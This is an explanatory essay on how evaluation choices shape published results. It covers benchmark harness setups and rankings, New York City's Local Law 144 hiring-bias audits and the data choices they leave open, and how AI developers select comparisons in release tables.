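Even when the questions are fixed, the evaluator has to decide how to ask them and how to read the answers. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, all similar to ones in published evaluations. The setups varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt, and whether the score came from the model's written answer or from the option to which it assigned the highest probability. Scores for gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89%, and four of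 the 12 models ranked first in at least one setup.

The details make both findings less dramatic. Two models between them took first place in 24 of the 26 setups, usually by a wide margin. The other two winners each came first once, one by a single question and the other by three. Under Parupudi's reference setup, gemma4-31b scored 88%, and its developer would have gained less than a point by choosing the best of the 26. For ten of the 12 models, the best setup adds at most 1.5 points to the reference score, and nearly all of the range lies below that score.

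A developer therefore gains little by optimizing the setup for its own model if the usual setup is already good. It could gain far more by running a competitor's model under a bad setup. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) finds much the same for six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Each model reaches or comes close to first place when it gets its best prompt and its rivals get their worst. When the rivals keep their published scores, the larger models move far less in the ranking. So when a company publishes a comparison with a rival product, how the rival was run deserves a closer look. A rival can be run badly without bad faith, because a company's engineers know their own model better.

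Rankings based on people's votes can be even more fragile when the leaders are close. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the ranking after removing the votes that most affected the order. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to change the top model. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, was notably sturdier. Removing one or two votes at random would almost never change the top model, so the finding mainly means that the top two models were practically tied and that which one came first matters little.

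### What is possible and what is common

Most of these experiments look for extremes. Roque and colleagues count a method as a possible winner if it ranks first on even one of more than 700 selections of four datasets. Parupudi counts a win even when the margin is a single question. This is a good way to find out what an audited party could do, but no audited party made the choices in these experiments, so they don't show how often selection happens or how extreme it usually is.

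Readers also can't tell from published results whether the datasets were chosen to favor a method. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tests a deliberately pointless method, which throws away the first quarter of every data series before comparing them. On twenty datasets chosen to make it look good, it beats the standard method every time. The same paper cites researchers who reported results on 48 of the archive's 85 datasets and explained that these were "small-scale". That may well have been the real reason, but an outsider has essentially no way to check.

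AI developers have room to select which results they publish. Lin and Lin collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and found scores for only 10.3% of the possible pairings. But scores can be missing for many innocent reasons. A benchmark may be newer than the model, too easy to be worth running, or irrelevant to the model's purpose.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign of strategic reporting, but its test covered only a small number of benchmarks. Its data collection also favored models that were not heavily optimized for a particular benchmark, and the effects of strategic reporting should be smallest in those models. Estimating these effects directly would require records of the evaluations that companies ran but did not publish.

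## New York City's hiring audits: which choices the rules leave open

New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes which metric an auditor must use and which groups to compare, but employers, vendors and auditors still make most of the choices about data. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published the detailed rule in April 2023, after two drafts and two public hearings.

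### What an employer has to do

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, the employer or employment agency that uses the tool must get the annual audit. The vendor has no such duty, but according to the department's FAQ, it may hire an auditor for its own tool and coordinate the data collection.

An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. In a January 2023 letter on the second draft of the rule, the AI consultant Jiahao Chen warned that an auditor could meet these conditions and still sign a contract restricting which tests it may run and report. The letter is in the city's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The conditions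 also don't govern who supplies the data, which normally come from the employer or the vendor.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer posts the results on its website, with the number of applicants in each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, the source of the data, and an explanation of it.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one worked example from the city's implementing rule, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

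Before any audit, the employer has to decide whether the law covers the tool, and in practice it is the first to do so. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other single factor, or is used to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. This coverage test drew more criticism in the comments than any question about data. The New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could use two tools, weight them equally, and have neither one covered.

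### Pooling data from several employers

Suppose an employer's tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.67. Other users of the same tool select 400 of 800 men and 392 of 800 women. Pooling all the data gives 460 of 1,000 men and 432 of 1,000 women selected, which raises the ratio to 0.94. Adding only 100 men and 100 women to the employer's own data, selected at the other users' rates, would raise it to 0.81.

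An employer may rely on an audit of several employers' pooled records if it contributed its own historical data or "has never used" the tool. In one of the rule's examples, even an employer with three years of statistically significant data may choose between an audit of its own records and a pooled audit. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, had asked whether the department intended to offer this choice, and the example in the final rule confirms that it did.

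The employer's own data can be a tiny part of the pool. Auditors who described their first audits for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the rule sets no minimum share and that almost any percentage would seem to satisfy it. In the rule's examples, the employer provides its records "for use and consideration", with no instruction on what the auditor must do with them. Often only the vendor can assemble a pool, and the employer decides whether to rely on it.

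There are good reasons to allow pooling. An employer new to a tool has no records of using it, and a small employer may have too few. If a small employer's tool selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.67, but one different decision in each group could make it 1.0. ADP, a payroll and personnel company with over a million client employers, argued that separate audits would duplicate much work and burden small and medium-sized businesses.

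ADP's argument is strongest when a tool works the same way everywhere, but many tools don't. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, which represents specialists in employee selection, noted that two employers may run different versions of an algorithm, and that even the same version can produce different results for managers and retail staff. Resolution Economics, a consulting firm, asked whether an audit of data about nurses and air traffic controllers would reveal anything about bias in selecting truck drivers. The city allows an employer hiring truck drivers to rely on such an audit if it is using the tool for the first time.

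Two commenters suggested ways to keep the benefits of pooling without hiding the individual employer's results. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted employers to use outside data only to supplement their own, to use no more of it than necessary, and to show their own data separately. Merve Hickok, an AI ethics consultant, proposed two analyses for tools that vendors tailor to each client, one across all clients and one for the client alone. For an employer with enough data, the second analysis would probably take little extra work, since the auditor already has the records. In the example above, applicants would then see the 0.67 next to the 0.94.

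### Which months, which places, which people

According to the FAQ, the law has "no specific requirement about the historical data" used in an audit, though the audit should explain any limits on that data. The one-year rule applies to the age of the audit, so a new audit can use old records.

Choosing which quarter to report could raise an employer's ratio. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply each quarter, and the tool's long-run selection rates are 30% for men and 22.5% for women, a ratio of 0.75. The ratio will vary by chance from quarter to quarter. The best of four quarters will typically show a ratio of about 0.89, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one will reach 0.8. An employer that reported only its best quarter would have to give a reason, but the rule has no standard for judging whether the reason is good enough.

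The employer usually makes this choice because it holds the records, though an auditor can object. It's hard to see how the city could have set one period for everyone. A firm that hires ten people a year may need several years of data, while a large one may have enough after a few months. Setting one geographic limit would be no easier. Auditors writing for IAPP thought a company could justifiably limit an audit to jobs in New York but might still need to include applicants from nearby states or farther away. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed a simple default in which an employer would use all its own data since the previous audit, or all available data if there had been none. That would have removed most of the employer's freedom to choose a period with favorable results, but it would also have included some records that no longer describe the tool.

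Even after the period and place are settled, someone has to decide how to count people who apply repeatedly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 from each group are selected. Five of the rejected women then apply ten more times each, without success. Counting people gives a ratio of 1.0. Counting applications gives 40 of 100 for men and 40 of 150 for women, a ratio of 0.67. The IAPP account mentions candidates who applied for dozens of positions at one organization. Keeping every application may skew the data, but removing some by hand may look like cherry-picking.

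Missing demographic data can distort the ratio without any deliberate choice. Applicants may decline to give their race or sex, and the same auditors found that many organizations are more likely to have this information for people who were interviewed or hired. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80. If the employer knows the sex of everyone selected but only half of those rejected, the audit covers 75 men and 70 women, and the ratio rises to 0.86. The employer must publish the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, here 55, but need not say how many of them the tool rejected, so readers can't correct the ratio from the required disclosures.

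### Test data

The rules allow test data when "insufficient historical data is available to conduct a statistically significant bias audit". An employer planning to use a tool for the first time or an agency whose six months of records are too few may use test data, but the employer in the rule's example with three years of statistically significant data may not. As written, this option is therefore narrower than pooling.

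The department has set no requirement for statistical significance and lets the auditor decide whether the historical data are sufficient. An employer that has never asked applicants for their race or sex has no usable records for an audit, however many people it has screened. In its FAQ, the department points such employers to test data. Chen had warned that employers would have no incentive to improve their collection of demographic information without minimum requirements for it.

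The rule defines test data only as "data used to conduct a bias audit that is not historical data". The summary of results must explain why the audit didn't use historical data and how the test data was generated or obtained, but the rule doesn't specify what the data must contain. Sapia.ai, a company that sells a chat-based interview tool, had asked whether data from other countries or from online survey workers would qualify. The department explains in its FAQ that it set no requirements, to allow flexibility while best practices develop.

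The contents of the test data can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50% of applicants with unbroken careers and 10% of those with a career gap. If 10% of the men who actually apply have a gap, compared with 40% of the women, the tool will advance 46% of men and 34% of women, a ratio of 0.74. If the vendor writes test résumés in which equal shares of men and women have gaps, the ratio will be 1.0. Resolution Economics pointed out more generally that simulated applicants can make a biased tool appear unbiased if their characteristics are distributed differently from those of real applicants. It suggested that the department require test data to include every predictor the tool might use and to match external benchmarks. A vendor could honestly defend the equal résumés as a test of whether the tool treats similar people alike, but they don't estimate the impact ratio among the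 employer's applicants.

Several business groups wanted audits to rely more on test data. BSA, a software trade group, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for test data to be the default in audits that vendors initiate. The software company SAP wanted audits to use only test data, because requiring historical data favors employers that have it. The New York Staffing Association said that most small employers and staffing firms don't collect demographic data. Commenters also repeatedly raised privacy concerns. Workday, which sells personnel software, said that contracts and laws restrict when a cloud provider can use its customers' data, and that nothing in the draft stopped auditors from reusing or selling applicants' personal information.

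The department probably made the better choice in keeping historical data as the norm, because data from actual use at least start from the deployment distribution rather than from someone's idea of it. These difficulties are still real, and the privacy objection applies to historical data of any quality.

### Small groups

If a very small group has the highest selection rate, every other group's impact ratio is calculated against that rate. Suppose a group with 1.5% of the data has a selection rate of 80%, and two larger groups have rates of 50% and 42%. The impact ratio for the group with the 42% rate is 0.53 if the auditor includes the small group and 0.84 if the auditor excludes it.

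The auditor decides whether to use the 2% exclusion, and the rule's wording appears to allow excluding one small group while keeping another. Any exclusion either raises the lowest ratio, which favors the employer, or leaves it unchanged. Excluding the group with the highest rate raises every other group's ratio, while excluding any other group removes only that group's ratio.

Excluding small groups often makes statistical sense. In a dataset of 1,000 applicants, 1.5% is 15 people. If five groups of that size each have a true selection rate of 50%, there is about a one-in-four chance that the tool will select at least 11 of the 15 people in at least one of them. Compared with that group, a large group with a 50% selection rate would have a ratio of 0.68 or lower.

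The second draft had no such exclusion. Chen pointed to one of the city's own examples, in which a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. That is just below the four-fifths threshold, but one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. He also raised a privacy problem. If a category has only one applicant and the audit reports that the tool selected none, anyone who knows that applicant learns the outcome. Holistic AI, an auditing company, cited federal guidance that limits such analysis to groups making up at least 2% of the labor force.

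A percentage cutoff is an odd way to deal with small groups, though. In the "culture fit" example, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties their group with one other for the highest rate. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people for a reliable rate. A minimum number of people per group would have addressed the problem more directly, and Sapia.ai had mentioned 30 as one possibility. Confidence intervals would have too, and Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University, had criticized their absence.

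A reader can undo this choice. The summary must give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the excluded group, and that group's selection or scoring rate. Dividing 42% by 80% recovers the 0.53. A reader has no comparable way to recover one employer's results from pooled data or to find the results for the unreported quarters.

### The cut-off

For tools that score applicants, the department set the audit's cut-off at the sample's median score, regardless of the cut-off the employer uses. For example, two groups of equal size could have normally distributed scores with the same spread and averages 0.2 standard deviations apart.

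| Share of all applicants who advance | Impact ratio of the lower-scoring group |
|---|---|
| Top three quarters | 0.92 |
| Top half (the city's rule) | 0.85 |
| Top quarter | 0.78 |
| Top tenth | 0.70 |
| Top hundredth | 0.59 |

An employer that interviews the top tenth would publish a ratio of 0.85, although the ratio among the people it interviews is 0.70. An employer that turns away only the bottom quarter would publish a ratio worse than its actual one.

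The job search site Indeed made both points in its comments and gave an example in which the ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.45 at a stricter cut-off. Holistic AI gave a more extreme example. If men all score around 50 and women score around either 25 or 75, the two sexes have equal scoring rates at the median, but an employer that takes the top fifth will hire almost only women. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology added that the scoring rate isn't a common metric in case law and doesn't appear in the standard texts on adverse impact.

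TruEra, a company that made software for testing AI models, defended the median. The first draft of the rules had compared groups' average scores, which depend on the scale a tool uses, and TruEra had recommended scoring rates instead. A fixed cut-off also prevents the employer from adjusting it to improve the result, and the auditor can apply it when a vendor doesn't know how its customers use the scores. When employers use the same tool with different cut-offs, there may be no single real cut-off to test.

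Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, proposed reporting the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles. This would keep a common standard, require no extra data, and show how quickly the ratio falls as the cut-off rises. The New York Civil Liberties Union and Indeed preferred auditing at the cut-off actually in use, which is more relevant to a single employer's applicants but harder to apply when data is pooled across employers.

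The rules leave some freedom over whether to treat a tool as scoring people or selecting them, and over what counts as being selected. Credo AI asked whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the tool together with the recruiters who act on its output. If the tool and the recruiters each have an impact ratio of 0.81, their combined ratio is 0.66. Either reading seems possible, because the rule's definition of selection rate covers people the employer moves forward as well as people the tool classifies.

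Tools that sort people into several classes raise a similar question. Suppose one labels 20% of men and 14% of women "strong", 40% of men and 46% of women "possible", and the rest "weak". If only "strong" counts as selected, the women's ratio is 0.70. If "possible" also counts, it is 1.0. The rule calls for separate calculations when a tool classifies people into specified groups, such as leadership styles. But auditors writing for IAPP considered whether to keep such classes, merge them into two, or convert them into scores, and concluded that the right choice depends on how the employer uses the labels. The auditor will probably have to learn that from the employer.

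## New York City's hiring audits: what the published results show

The audits that employers have posted under Local Law 144 show how they and their auditors used the freedom the rules leave them. Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect all of these audits. The city keeps no public collection, so from July 2023 the researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching employers' careers pages, job listings and privacy policies, auditors' websites, and other researchers' lists. For the period up to early November 2024, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting one organization's results for one tool and one type of job in one year as an audit. Thirty-one organizations, including some vendors, had posted the audits, and 11 auditors had conducted them. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

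Employers and auditors often overwrote the old report by posting the new year's at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report because it disappeared before they saved a proper copy. From the others they extracted each group's applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio, along with the auditor, the type of data and the period. Many of these details were missing. In 62% of the audits they couldn't tell which job the tool was for, and in 86% they couldn't find the date the employer first used it, which the law requires employers to disclose. Some tables gave selection rates that didn't match the counts beside them. The researchers recorded these as published, because correcting them would have meant guessing which number was wrong.

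### Random numbers, shared results and old data

Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell.

Some of the test data had no connection to the tool. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number function in Python. Every group then has the same chance of scoring above the median, regardless of how the real tool treats people. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, random scores typically give an impact ratio of about 0.96. With 20 of each, the ratio falls below 0.8 about a third of the time. A careful reader can see that the scores are random, so this seems more like carelessness or box-ticking than concealment, but the document doesn't establish the motive. Another audit used test data that produced equal selection rates for every group.

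Different employers also posted identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". These entries match on the tool, the group, the number of applicants and usually the impact ratio and dates, with no explanation. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seem to include results from the same analyses. Every duplicate came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. Pooling applicants across employers is legal and a likely explanation, but someone who applied to Pfizer can't tell from its report how many of the people counted also applied there. The 116 audits therefore contain fewer than 116 independent sets of results.

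The period covered by the data also varied. The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, nearly always with the same auditor and type of data. The two audits of HackerRank's plagiarism detector appeared to use data from the same period. RippleMatch's second audit used more recent data, and the second audit of Paradox's tools combined recent and older data.

The choice of period can matter a lot if a tool has changed. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women in its first year. The vendor then revises it, and in the second year it selects 40% of men and 38% of women. If the numbers of applicants stay the same, an audit could report a ratio of 0.75 from the first year's data, 0.95 from the second year's or 0.85 from both. Version numbers would help a reader interpret the difference, but the reports often lacked them.

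### Ratios below 0.8 and above 1

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

This doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate, because a group can have a low ratio by chance. A comparison by race and sex together can have 14 groups, and having more groups makes it more likely that at least one will have a low ratio. Suppose 2,800 applicants are spread evenly over 14 groups, and the tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection. More often than not, at least one group will have a ratio below 0.8. If the auditor divides the same people only into men and women, that will almost never happen.

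Gerchick and colleagues also treated each audit's results by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined as separate sets. Of those sets, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the sets with a ratio below 0.8, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group had the low rate or which group it was compared with. This could be due to chance variation in small groups or to real differences between tools and jobs.

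In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rule requires. This figure mostly reflects one auditor's method, because all but one of these audits were again DCI Consulting Group's work on HireVue tools for the same four employers. DCI described a way of aggregating the data in which the comparison group was sometimes not the most selected group. The other audit seems to have chosen its comparison group from those with more than 2% of the data, but still published a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate.

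Dividing by a rate that isn't the highest makes every ratio higher than it should be. Suppose an audit reports ratios of 1.25, 1.0 and 0.9, all calculated against the same comparison group. Dividing each by 1.25 gives the ratios the rule requires, which are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.72, so the group reported at 0.9 is actually below four-fifths. The 53% figure uses the ratios as published and might be higher if every auditor had followed the definition.

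### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter by assuming that all of them belonged to one group. The lowest possible selection rate for that group assumes the tool rejected them all, and the highest assumes it selected them all:

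lowest rate = selected / (known + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

Suppose a tool selected 400 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another 500 applicants is unknown. The published rate is 40%. If all 500 belong to the group, the true rate could be as low as 400/1,500, or 27%, if none of them were selected, and as high as 900/1,500, or 60%, if all of them were. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the published impact ratio is 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. The range is much wider for very small groups. If the tool selected 4 of 10 known members, the same 500 unknown applicants would mean the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

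Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind this figure is extreme. It also can't hold for every group in an audit at once, because the same 500 people can't all be Black and all be Asian. The 70% is therefore the share of ratios that could individually be below 0.8, not an estimate of how many are.

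A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it would also make up 100 of the 500 unknown ones. Its rate would be between 36% and 45%, and its impact ratio between 0.73 and 0.91. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 falls to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the wider bounds partly because research suggests that people who don't give their race or sex differ from those who do.

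Much of this uncertainty arises because the employer doesn't have to publish how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, though it probably has that number. If the employer also reported that the tool had selected 200 of the 500 unknown applicants, the group's rate would be between 31% and 50%, even under the extreme assumption.

### Counting ratios and counting audits

An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), gives a much more favorable impression. It collected 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios and put the share above 0.8 at 96%. The paper at one point calls this a share of reports, which is impossible with 13 reports, since 12 of 13 is 92%. Gerchick and colleagues cite it as a share of ratios, which must be right, but *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, repeats the mistake by calling it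 a share of audits. Wright and colleagues also write that only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, which would leave nearly 98% above it, so low ratios were rare by either figure.

Ratios below 0.8 can be rare overall and still appear in many audits. If ten audits report 25 ratios each, and five of them include one ratio below 0.8, then only 2% of the ratios are low but half the audits contain one. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected had about 30 ratios each. The nine low ratios could have come from a single report or from nine different reports, so anywhere from 8% to 69% of the reports could have contained one. Gerchick and colleagues found 53%, which is within that range, although their sample is larger and later.

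Counting audits tends to make the results look worse, because a single small group can give an audit its only low ratio. Counting ratios tends to make the results look better, because every comparison in an audit includes at least one group with the highest rate, and that group's ratio is normally 1 by definition. Both methods ignore how many people a ratio covers, so a ratio for 40 applicants counts as much as one for 40,000.

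### Which employers publish

For their main search, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They spent up to half an hour per employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers found 18 employers (5%) with an audit report and 13 with a notice telling applicants about the tool, which the law also requires. Emails to the employers turned up two reports that the students had missed.

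The 5% is not a compliance rate, because employers can lack a public report for many reasons. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden the report somewhere on its website, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider usually can't tell which employers are in violation, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool.

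An employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost much more. The law doesn't prevent an employer's own audit from being used against it in court, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine. In interviews for *Auditing Work*, a companion study by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), several auditors described clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their search began, but the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

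Even moderate self-selection could make the published audits misleading. Suppose half of all audits find a low ratio. If employers publish 5% of those audits and 20% of the others, then 80% of the published audits will be free of low ratios, compared with 50% of all audits.

The auditors' accounts are better evidence that employers withhold bad audits than the 96% figure is. If a typical audit had 25 ratios and one was below 0.8, 96% of the ratios would be above 0.8 even if no employer withheld anything. About half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found had a ratio below 0.8, so employers clearly published many unfavorable results. Some employers probably withhold bad audits, but nobody knows how many.

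The city, too, has had difficulty telling what it means when an employer discloses nothing. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. In reviews of the same 32 companies, the city found one problem and the state auditors found at least 17, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The post also says the city received just two complaints in two years.

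Enforcement may get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will be more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. If stricter enforcement pushes reluctant employers to publish, the average published ratio could get worse even if the tools don't.

### What auditors say about the data

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits, most of them from firms that perform audits or help companies prepare for them. The interviewees described choices that don't appear in the finished reports.

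Getting the data was often the hardest part of auditing. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but the vendor may hold the records. Some vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive information, and nondisclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get the necessary data.

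The same auditor said that the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to sample records, and that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." This person denied ever doing so. The auditor was in a position to know, so this is good evidence that cherry-picking would be easy, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it. Auditors who cherry-pick are also unlikely to agree to an interview. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined.

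Selective retesting can bias published results even if nobody chooses which rows to include. One interviewee said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first but gave full access once the initial results indicated a problem. More data should make the second result more accurate, but a client whose first result was good by luck is never retested. Suppose a tool has a 40% chance of an acceptable result on any one sample. If the auditor retests it once on a fresh sample whenever the first result is bad, the chance of publishing an acceptable result rises to 64%. Everyone involved could sincerely believe they were only fixing a data problem. Another auditor recalled that clients often first responded to bad results by saying they must have sent the wrong data.

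Auditors also described people filling in missing demographics, which the city prohibits. Some guessed race or sex from applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because roughly half the national population is female. Such errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and a tool selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women, a ratio of 0.70. If the guesses are wrong for a fifth of each sex, the apparent rates are 47% and 38%, and the ratio rises to 0.81.

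One auditor who was interviewed objected to how New York defines the impact ratio. Analysts traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the data, but New York compares every group with whichever one had the highest rate. The auditor thought this undermined the statistics and made cherry-picking easier. The statistical objection is sound, because the top group's rate may be partly due to luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. The cherry-picking objection is less convincing, because the rule leaves auditors little to choose if they follow it and agree on which groups are eligible.

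### What one vendor's records show

Published audits don't include the underlying records that researchers need to find out how a tool affects applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants using online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, before New York began enforcing its law. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics had no power to edit or veto the research.

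Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8, and pymetrics researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier pooled analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact on them, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact on them.

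This study also lacks data on race for about 60% of the applicants. It covers one vendor, and its results can't be applied to the tools in the New York reports. But it shows, with real applicants, that a pooled ratio can comfortably pass the four-fifths rule even when dozens of positions fail it. *Applied and Filtered* found something similar in Barcelona, where overall hiring rates by gender looked fair but there were five disparities at particular stages or for particular kinds of job, including a ratio of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary positions.

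## Capability results: benchmarks, setups and comparisons chosen by AI developers

Unlike New York employers, who publish audits of their hiring tools because a law requires it, AI developers publish capability scores mostly to win customers. They largely decide which benchmarks to run, which rivals to include and how to run each model.

### Inside a release table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of the same name in September 2026, contains 40 rows of test results. It compares the model with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Six rows concern alignment, roughly whether a model stays within what its users want, and the other 34 measure what it can do.

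A complete comparison over those 34 rows would contain 136 scores for the four competing models. OpenAI printed 68, exactly half.

| Competing model | Rows with a score, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 |

Eight rows list no competitor. Of the other 26, Astra beats every listed competitor in 20, ties for first in one, and trails in five.

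OpenAI did print those five. Two of them are composite indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. On the general index, Astra scored 61.2, behind all three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. On the coding index, Astra came third. Astra led on most of the individual tests in OpenAI's table but on neither of the indexes Artificial Analysis had assembled. OpenAI's choice of tests could explain this, or Astra may have improved most at things the indexes give little weight, such as operating a computer.

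Many of the blanks are probably there because OpenAI had almost no time to test Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. ARC Prize's *Results*, a public list of model scores, dates the first to September 1 and the second to September 2, the same day as GPT-6.

Five of the 34 rows come from tests that OpenAI built and kept internal, so nobody outside the company can rerun them. Astra is first in all five, though only three include a competitor. One of the five is a new version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which OpenAI made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months because it was concerned that models had seen older ones in training. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, but a reader who saw only the 100% would have a very different impression of Astra.

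The footnotes describe several differences in test setup:

- On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Astra received an extra instruction to follow a project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it adapted this from its own coding product and did not optimize it for the test. Astra still finished slightly behind Claude Fable 5 on both versions.
- On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and had one of its own models, GPT-5.4, grade the answers.
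- Anthropic had modified two of the benchmarks when it tested Claude. OpenAI used figures that reflect the modifications for one of them, BenchCAD, but used the official settings for the other, OSWorld 2.0.
- Each score is the highest a model reached at any effort setting, which controls how long it reasons.

I don't see a consistent bias in these choices, and OpenAI disclosed all of them. Using Anthropic's modified version of BenchCAD, for example, may well have helped Claude. But only a patient reader will work out that two adjacent numbers came from different procedures, and most people who repeat the numbers won't have read the footnotes.

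### Benchmarks that drop out

OpenAI featured GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the model did particularly well on this kind of task, from law to accounting. Nine months later, OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI may have omitted it because GDPval had become too easy, because it preferred newer tests of the same skills (several are in the table), or because the result was disappointing.

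Developers sometimes give their reasons for dropping a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that OpenAI helped select in 2024, and most developers reported scores on it for a long time. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to the research organization Epoch AI.

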